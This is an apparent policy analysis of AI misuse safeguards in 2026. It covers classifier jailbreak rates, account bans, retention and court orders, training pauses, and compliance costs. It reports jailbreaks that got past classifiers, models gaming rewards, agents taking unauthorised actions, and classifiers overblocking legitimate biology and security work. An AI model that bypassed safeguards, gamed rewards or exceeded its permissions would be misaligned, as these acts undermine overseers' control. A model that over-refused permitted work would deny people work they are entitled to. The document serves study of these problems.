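The most complete published figures come from narrower classifiers that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) tested them with 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power.

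Both the refusal rate and the computing required have since fallen. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that works in stages, as OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents does. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used a fortieth of the computing needed to run the most demanding stage on every request. At that rate, a service with 100 million requests a day would still refuse 50,000 of them, probably nearly all wrongly.

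These rates would be hard to match in cybersecurity, where harmful and harmless requests look much more alike. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in just under 5% of sessions at launch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A session can contain many requests, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, but the gap is large. Anthropic didn't report how much computing power the new classifiers use.

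In return, the classifiers seem to block most attacks. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress on its hacking tests with the classifiers on. An outside tester combined harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of the requests. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours on attempts and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

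Earlier experience suggests that such track records don't last. The 2025 classifiers also withstood thousands of hours of attack by invited testers, but when Anthropic opened a version to the public that February, someone found a universal jailbreak within a week. Anthropic now says it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It wants to make finding them slow and difficult enough that it can notice the attempts and respond before anyone uses the jailbreaks widely. The classifiers therefore depend partly on account records, because an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts leaves evidence of each one.

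Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government restricted access to it because Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same software flaws. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also causes more false alarms in routine coding.

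Anthropic then drafted a scale for jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other factors. Amazon's finding would rank very low on this scale. Anthropic designed the scale after the dispute, so it has an interest in the result, but the principle is sensible, because a government that treats every bypass as an emergency will often restrict a model for producing something that people can get elsewhere.

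The fallback model, which answers blocked requests, needs protection too. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

### Banned accounts and unnoticed misuse

Companies also look for misuse after it happens and close the accounts responsible. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. A month later Anthropic reported that attackers had got past Claude's safety training and used the model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banned the accounts as it found them and warned the victims.

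The espionage case shows that account monitoring can interrupt a serious attack. But the group had already broken into a small number of its targets when Anthropic stopped it. Banning its accounts may not have ended the attack, because the group could have opened new ones or switched to another model.

The number of banned accounts is an even worse measure of how much misuse there is, because it also depends on how hard the company looks for misuse. If a company bans 1,000 accounts one year and 2,000 the next, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have become twice as good at finding it.

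A company could estimate what it misses by comparing two separate ways of finding misuse. Suppose its classifiers identify 200 abusive accounts in a month, while victims and other companies report 50, of which the classifiers had already found 40. The classifiers caught 80% of the reported accounts. If they also caught 80% of the rest, there were about 250 abusive accounts altogether:

**estimated total = (found by method A × found by method B) ÷ found by both**

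This method, which ecologists also use to count fish, works only if being found one way doesn't make an account more likely to be found the other way. Careful attackers probably escape both, so the true total would be higher than 250. Calculations of this kind can't count misuse that leaves no trace.

### Models that anyone can download

These limits don't apply to an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it, and anyone with the right skills can remove its safety training. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are now some months behind the strongest closed ones.

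That gap may not matter for less advanced attacks. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that could reproduce both the flaw-finding and the attack code in Amazon's report on Fable 5. An attacker who wanted to do only that could have used Kimi and avoided Anthropic's classifiers.

Limits on closed models therefore mainly give defenders time. If open models catch up in six months, defenders with early access have about six months to find and repair the flaws that the new models can exploit. Anthropic also tries to keep the gap between closed and open models from shrinking. Some of Fable's classifiers are meant to detect distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on answers collected in bulk from another.

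Moonshot tried a different approach with its next major model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which still works after people download the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. A capable programmer can work out a lot about attacking software from knowing how software works, and the same seems to be true of models. Someone who downloads the model could also train it on the missing material. Still, the removal burdens users much less than a classifier does, because they don't have to identify themselves or let a company read their requests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka,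 2026) notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a general index on 3 December, so the removal does not seem to have made it much worse at other things.

### Legitimate work refused

An average refusal rate doesn't show how refusals are spread among users. If a classifier interrupts 5% of sessions, it might interrupt every user in one session out of 20, or it might interrupt one user in 20 every time. Security engineers and biologists are closer to the second case because most of their work resembles something the classifiers are designed to detect.

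In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton describes how Claude Code refused one of his requests as a violation of Anthropic's rules and invited him to apply for verification. He applied and got approval a few days later. That wait is tolerable for a planned project, but not for a company under attack, as Hugging Face was when it had to use Chinese models.

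Approved users can still face refusals. Anthropic warns verified users that its classifiers may still block permitted work. At OpenAI, users with only Daybreak Blue access still get the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest model.

Biologists lost more, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about symptoms and test results. In August it retrained the classifier and cut these blocks by about 85%, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic conceded that this left Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The difficulty is partly inherent. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a classifier would have trouble telling that project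 from an attempt to make a poison.

The classifiers also interfere with work in other fields. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, although the two are the same model. paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards intervening in unrelated tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a gap of only 0.7 points between Fable 5.2 and its unrestricted version, which scored higher, on a related test of scientific tasks. Because the tests differ, this shows only that the loss in performance can be small.

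The companies seem to be getting better at avoiding false positives. Pogorelec reports that in early use, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. If so, most of the refusals that disappeared were unnecessary. But outsiders can't easily check this, because a classifier that had simply become more lenient would also block fewer requests.

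### People who can't or won't prove who they are

Verification suits established companies best. An independent researcher can apply for the lowest tier at either company, but neither accepts individuals for the tier that covers break-in tests, however skilled they are. A firm founded six months ago with no accreditation can't meet Anthropic's requirements for that tier. Some people have no valid photo ID, and those who work under a pseudonym, which is common among security researchers, may not want to link their legal name to a record of everything they ask.

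Nationality rules can also exclude people. The government's restriction on Fable 5 in June applied only to foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at the moment of use, so it suspended the model for everyone, including Americans. Public access returned on 1 July, 19 days later. A company could have followed the order more precisely if it had already required every user to submit a passport.

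Users without access may lose a good deal, though how much is hard to measure. According to Pogorelec, a security firm that Anthropic didn't name found that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the bugs Mythos 5.2 discovered. A bank with access could find those bugs, but a small hospital or a volunteer software project without access would not.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. The companies face few outside constraints on these decisions. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a user's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic's guide to the programme mentions no independent appeal. OpenAI considers, among other things, whether an applicant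 can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which favours people who are already well known.

One compromise is to give users a model's findings without direct access to the model. Anthropic's large business customers can have Mythos 5.2 scan their code for flaws through Claude Security, even if they have not joined the verification programme. They get a list of flaws to fix, with much less opportunity to use the model against other people's systems. Extending such a service to small organisations would help more defenders than asking each of them to qualify for a tier.

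### How long companies keep the conversations

To spot misuse spread over many requests, a company has to store those requests for a while. In June, Anthropic therefore began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days, even for businesses that had paid for a service that stored nothing. It promised not to train models on this data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after the 30 days in almost all cases.

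Banks, healthcare providers and law firms objected that they could not adopt the models under the data retention requirement without breaking privacy rules, and Microsoft restricted their use by its own staff, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic gave way within three months. Eligible businesses can again use the models without Anthropic keeping their data, though 30-day retention remains the default for Mythos.

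For the longer term, Anthropic is building Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which uses automated monitors to check conversations stored on the customer's own systems. According to The Stack, a member of Anthropic's technical staff said more than 100 customers had helped develop it. OpenAI has a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, which customers of its GPT-6 Cyber model must set up if they want OpenAI to store nothing. Both systems could reduce the conflict between privacy and monitoring, but a dishonest customer may find it easier to interfere with a monitor that runs where the customer keeps the data.

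Ordinary users have less bargaining power. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, then normally erases them within 30 days. Under terms announced in August 2025, Anthropic keeps consumers' chats for up to five years if they allow training on their data, and for 30 days if they don't. It may keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems flag them as violations, so a user whose chat is wrongly flagged can also lose some privacy.

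### When a court wants the logs

A court can order a company to keep conversations it promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train ChatGPT, and wanted evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced them. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The order did not affect business customers whose contracts meant that OpenAI stored nothing.

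OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. In November the judge ordered it to give the newspapers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations from about two years, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

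The court did limit the damage. The sample was a small part of what OpenAI held, and the lawyers had to keep it confidential. But removing names does not always make a conversation anonymous. Someone who mentions her rare illness, her job and her village may be easy to recognise. The users who had the 20 million conversations were not parties to the case, and most will never know whether a lawyer read theirs.

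Neither order was about AI safety, but both show that logs kept for one purpose can be used for others, such as a copyright case, a divorce or a police investigation. A 30-day limit on keeping logs reduces what a court can demand from the company, but the court can still demand any logs the company has.

### Patterns without names

AI companies can also study how people use their models without having employees read individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this. It works in four steps:

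1. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again leaving out anything private.
4. The system discards groups with too few users, and a model checks the rest for personal information before any employee sees them.

An analyst might learn that many people ask for help with tax returns, but not who they are or what they earn. The method can also expose misuse that no single conversation would reveal. With Clio, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam. Each request looked acceptable, but together they followed an obvious pattern.

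Closing those accounts meant linking the pattern to particular users, which the system otherwise avoids. A company that saw only totals could learn that misuse was happening but couldn't stop the people responsible.

Clio's minimum group size protects privacy but also hides rare dangers. If Clio showed only groups with at least 1,000 users, 20 people planning an attack would never appear as a group of their own. Lowering the minimum to ten might reveal them, but it would also reveal a support group for a rare disease. The models that write and check the summaries can also make mistakes, and users cannot find out whether a private detail appeared in a summary.

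Clio also doesn't remove the need for logs. It has to read complete conversations to produce its summaries, so the company must store those conversations at least until Clio has finished. Even if OpenAI's staff had seen only summaries, the newspapers could still have demanded the 20 million conversations.

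## How much do the tools slow AI developers?

Monitoring continuously uses some of the leading AI developers' computing power, though the amount looks modest. New safeguards were more disruptive in 2026, interrupting the developers' work for days to weeks, but companies could have avoided some of this disruption by installing the same safeguards earlier.

### The steady cost of monitoring

The only published figure for a leading developer's own research comes from OpenAI, which estimated in August 2026 that its new monitors use roughly 20% as much inference computing as the agents they monitor. Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting the model in training. The 20% is an average, and OpenAI says the figure varies substantially between types of training and testing.

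SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* calls the computing power used by OpenAI's new safety monitoring a "substantial compute tax". OpenAI will not bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the company has to buy more computing power or do less with what it has.

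Much of the burden falls on research, because every attempt a model makes at a task during reinforcement learning is inference. But OpenAI requires the monitoring mainly for work that involves tools, which leaves out the long first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The overhead for the whole company is therefore less than 20%:

**total overhead = share of computing that is monitored × 0.20**

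If half of a developer's computing is monitored, the overhead is 10% of the total. The developer then needs 1.1 times as much computing power to do the same work. If its computing power doubles at a steady rate, the wait for that extra tenth is:

**delay = doubling time × log₂(1 + total overhead)**

Growing by 10% takes about 0.1375 of a doubling (log₂ 1.1), so a developer whose computing power doubles every year would be about 0.1375 years, or 50 days, behind. Its computing power would keep doubling every year, so the delay would stay at about 50 days for each later milestone.

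| Share of computing monitored | Total overhead | Delay if computing doubles every year | Delay if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 10 days | 5 days |
| 50% | 10% | 50 days | 25 days |
| 100% | 20% | 96 days | 48 days |

This calculation assumes that progress depends only on computing power. If a developer is short of good ideas or skilled researchers instead, losing computing power delays it by less than 50 days. The calculation also assumes that the developer cannot buy extra chips to make up the difference, and that the monitored share and the 20% stay constant. Extending the monitoring from half of all computing to all of it would add 46 days to the delay. Monitors that use less computing power would shorten it.

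A delay of 50 days matters more in a race. A developer six months ahead of a rival that does no monitoring would lose more than a quarter of its lead. This is one reason OpenAI wants its competitors to follow the same rules, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

The tools also take up staff time continually, though the companies have published no estimate of how much. People have to investigate alerts, repair faulty monitors and write up the evidence that a training run is safe. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The effect on speed depends on when staff write it. Spending two weeks on the documentation before each three-month run would make the cycle about 16% longer,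 but writing most of it during the previous run would delay the next one very little.

### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or restricted some of their work in 2026 to improve their safeguards:

| Company and date | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Training of Mythos Preview, which went back to an earlier version | Three days of training discarded |
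| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month |
| Anthropic, spring | Most new product features | Until teams met set criteria, mostly by early summer |
| OpenAI, July | Runs of its leading models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Different for each workload |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
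| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Anthropic, August | Hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Briefly for internal tests; several weeks for the environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days at most |

A reinforcement learning environment is a set of practice tasks with a program that scores the results. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and some contained tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. During the month-long freeze on changes to the environments, staff rebuilt the checking process and flagged more than 10% of the environments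 in use. Each of these had to be repaired before it could be used again. The freeze was a smaller restriction than a halt in training.

In the same period, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If they stayed for two to three months, they did about 25 to 38 person-years of this work. Some researchers also moved from training models to working on safeguards. Most of the immediate loss was probably in product development, since the 150 engineers would otherwise have been building features.

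OpenAI's first interruption came more suddenly, straight after the Hugging Face attack. The company paused the runs that seemed most dangerous, restored a limited way to execute code "fairly quickly", and then decided case by case which other work could resume. It later wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. In August Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment research, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

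OpenAI's broader pause in September began with a single training run, which the company stopped after a research model got online on 20 September. It then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon dates the wider decision to 25 September in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, so the full halt may have lasted only six days.

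Assuming a price of $2 an hour per chip, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 11 days would cost a developer about $53 million. The developer would lose much less money if it could move the chips to customer services or smaller experiments, but the halted research would still be late.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops and new issues emerge. Repeated halts could slow a developer more than monitoring does. One 11-day halt every three months would take 44 days a year, or 12% of the time available for the affected work. Monitoring causes a single 50-day delay, but the losses from halts could add up year after year unless staff used the halts to prepare and then caught up.

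### Safeguards installed late and delays chosen for safety

A developer that lacks a safeguard when it needs one has to stop and build it. If the same engineers had built it six months earlier, they would have spent as many hours on it, but nobody else would have had to wait. The delay comes from installing the tool late, and the developer could avoid it next time.

Much of OpenAI's summer delay came from work it could have done before July, namely strengthening its sandboxes and extending its monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff said they were slowing testing while they upgraded security. OpenAI has also had to review its models' past activity and has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*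 (2026). Better limits and live monitoring would have left it with fewer incidents to investigate.

Other delays were deliberate. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold while it trained smaller models, tested its safeguards on them and looked for evidence that they were aligned. A sandbox installed in advance could not have replaced that evidence, because it depends on how the new models behave. Similarly, Anthropic discarded three days of training after staff saw Mythos Preview learning to game its rewards, and went back to a version from before this began.

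OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks partly to make overdue repairs and partly because of its own policy. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and widen its monitoring. But as Fortune noted, its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on severe risks, also committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of danger. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. If the pause was over when OpenAI announced it on 18 August, it had begun by 4 August, before that determination, so the policy alone does not explain it.

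The September pause was also mixed. The repair to the faulty restriction was overdue, and OpenAI could probably have finished it without stopping everything. But it chose to keep its most capable models paused until it had also tested its own defences by attacking them. According to Reuters, the agents that carried out these attacks also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used web compression tool, and its maintainers have since released a fix. The pause therefore improved security even for people who never use OpenAI's models.

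Early investment also has drawbacks. Anthropic postponed product features for its spring security effort and still had to pause the partner-run tests, which that effort had overlooked. A company may also spend money on the wrong safeguard if it invests before an incident has shown exactly what fails.

### New models kept coming

Neither the pauses nor the better safeguards stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from releasing new models over these four months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August, but by November it had released the model and updated it to GPT-6.2 Astra.

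The safeguards may still have slowed development. Without the pauses, the same models might have appeared earlier, or stronger ones might have appeared on the same dates. Nobody can observe what would have happened in the autumn of 2026 without them. Comparing the two companies doesn't help much either, because both interrupted their work that summer, and they differ in staff, chips and research methods.

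Release dates are also a poor measure of research speed. A model released in September may have finished most of its training before July, in which case a summer pause would delay a later model. A company can make up for lost time by shortening other stages, such as product testing, which would hide the delay and might create new risks.

Faster research could easily outweigh a delay of a few weeks. If METR is right that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before, the company could lose a month to safeguards and still make more progress in a year than it used to. But a month's pause would also lose it about twice as much progress as before. Developers may therefore find pauses harder to accept as AI speeds up their research, even though that is when safety researchers most want extra time.

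Companies also mean different things by "slowing down." In August, The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. By the end of that month, the company had said that it went several weeks without its higher-risk training environments and that some were still paused. Both accounts can be true if most of its training continued, but outsiders can learn little from a company's statement that it has not slowed down unless the company lists what it has paused.

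### Legal duties in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or mark exams. Four of its articles set out most of these duties:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.
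- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign trained people to oversee it, and to keep the logs under their own control for at least six months.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. The duties can't yet have slowed anyone much, except companies preparing early.

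Storing the logs should be cheap. A service with 10 million runs a day that kept one megabyte of logs per run would accumulate about 1,800 terabytes in six months. At a typical cloud price of around two cents per gigabyte a month, storing that much would cost less than $40,000 a month. Paying qualified people to oversee the system and read its logs would probably cost much more.

A coding agent inside an AI company is not automatically a high-risk system, so these four articles may not apply to the research in which the 2026 incidents happened. Since August 2025, separate EU rules have required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules a year later.

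California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, as TensorFeed notes. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not require outside audits or prescribe what a company must log.

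OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that explains how its practices meet both the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI applies its risk assessments under the framework to the models it has released, and in some cases to internal models that might get around oversight. The company says its Preparedness Framework goes further than the law. The laws therefore add less work for OpenAI than for a company starting from nothing, and the added work is mainly writing and reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic attributed the 2026 pauses to incidents, security work and their own policies, not to either law.

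The laws could still cause delays. A developer that must publish a safety report with each new model can't release the model until the report is ready. But the maximum penalty under the Californian law is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to its main duties. A large developer in a close race might find the fine cheaper than a week's delay, though it would also have to consider its reputation.

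### What compliance costs, and who can afford it

The best-known estimates of compliance costs cover the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems and date from 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The European Commission produced one set for its impact assessment, drawing on a study led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, used some of the same data to produce a much higher total.

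| What the estimate covers | Source | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements for one system that costs €170,000 | European Commission | €6,000–7,000 |
| Checking that the system complies | European Commission | €3,000–7,500 |
| Human oversight by an organisation using the system | European Commission | €5,000–8,000 a year |
| Setting up a quality management system | CEPS study | €193,000–330,000 |
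| The whole European economy over five years | Center for Data Innovation | €31 billion |

Building and checking a compliant system adds about 5–9% to its price, by the Commission's figures. The CEPS researchers objected to the €31 billion total because the requirements cover only high-risk systems and because many companies already meet some of them. The second reason matters for all these estimates, since a bank that already logs its credit decisions pays little extra to log those made by AI, while a new company has to build everything.

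All of these figures are forecasts based on assumed staff hours and wages, made before the law's text was final and before companies used AI agents widely. They also cover ordinary business software, and are not a reliable guide to the cost of monitoring an agent that works for 30 hours. AI could now do some of the paperwork.

Setting up a quality management system, the procedures a company follows to keep its products up to standard, is a heavier burden for small firms. It costs about 2–3% of a year's revenue for a company that brings in €10 million, but at most 0.03% for one that brings in €1 billion. The small company also has fewer products over which to spread the cost. The Center for Data Innovation estimated that a business with revenue of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. This is close to a worst case, since it assumes the business has no quality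 management system yet.

The EU tries to reduce the burden on small firms with simplified documentation and lower maximum fines. California exempts smaller developers from most of its duties, which apply in full only to companies with both a very large model and high revenue. A small firm can also rent a model that the developer monitors and pay only for controls on its own systems, so the rules may push some firms to rent models rather than build them.

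### Approval by people and by software

Companies that sell software development tools often say that good controls speed work up. They argue that engineers release changes more often when automatic tests catch mistakes early, and that a person needs to look only at the unusual cases. Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for one such company, JFrog, make a version of this argument for AI agents in *Agentic process evidence*. They propose attaching a signed record to every change an agent makes, showing which model and tools the agent used and who is responsible. Software would compare the record with the company's rules and block any change that has no record, and people would step in only when needed. The proposal is plausible, but the paper reports no results from using it.

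Older forms of approval have been studied more. DORA, a research programme that Google Cloud now runs, has surveyed software professionals since 2014. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported early results in their 2018 book *Accelerate*. Teams that needed approval from outside the team, such as from a manager or a committee, released changes less often, took longer to get each one to users and recovered more slowly from failures. Their changes caused failures about as often as other teams' changes did.

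DORA's 2019 report also found that organisations requiring such outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be among the lowest performers, and it found no sign that their changes failed less often. DORA recommends that colleagues review each other's changes during development and use automated tests to find faults. In its surveys, teams that automate their tests and releases tend to be both faster and more reliable.

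These results only partly support the vendors' claim. They suggest that automated checks are compatible with fast work and that committee approval often isn't worth the delay. But *Accelerate* also reported that teams with no approval process performed well, as did teams that used peer review. If controls themselves made teams faster, teams without any should have done worse. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no clear relationship with performance.

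The surveys also show only correlation. Suppose outside approval has no effect on speed, and consider 100 banks and 100 startups. Banks run older, more complicated software, so 60% of them are slow, compared with 20% of startups. Banks also face stricter rules, so 80% of them require outside approval, compared with 20% of startups. If approval is unrelated to speed within each group, 52% of the firms that require it would be slow, compared with 28% of the firms that don't.

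| | Organisations | Slow ones |
|---|---|---|
| With outside approval | 80 banks and 20 startups | 48 + 4 = 52 |
| Without outside approval | 20 banks and 80 startups | 12 + 16 = 28 |

In this example, organisations with outside approval are nearly twice as likely to be slow, but removing the approval would not speed up any of them. The cause could also run the other way, because a company that has had several serious failures may respond by setting up an approval committee. DORA's researchers test their explanations statistically, but they can't rule out these possibilities with a survey in which people describe their own teams. Google also sells software development tools, so it benefits if companies believe that automation works.

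The trade-off may be changing as AI writes more code. Kainan and Hershman quote Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and engineers approved it. In DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, teams using more AI released more software, but their releases were less stable. A committee that meets once a week could not keep up with that much code, so automated checks may become necessary whether or not they save time.

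DORA's results on outside approval are more relevant to a rule that a developer must document a training run's safety before continuing than to audits of AI companies. An approval committee holds up every change until it has decided, and such a rule also makes people wait. METR's staff at Anthropic, however, can examine the company's safeguards while training continues, and they have no power to stop it.

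DORA's surveys measure failures that engineers can usually undo within hours, such as a software change that breaks a website, so a fast team can tolerate an occasional mistake. An approval committee that prevented one disaster in ten years would look useless in DORA's data, because the ordinary failure rate would barely change. But a slow approval could be well worth the delay for an action that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model.
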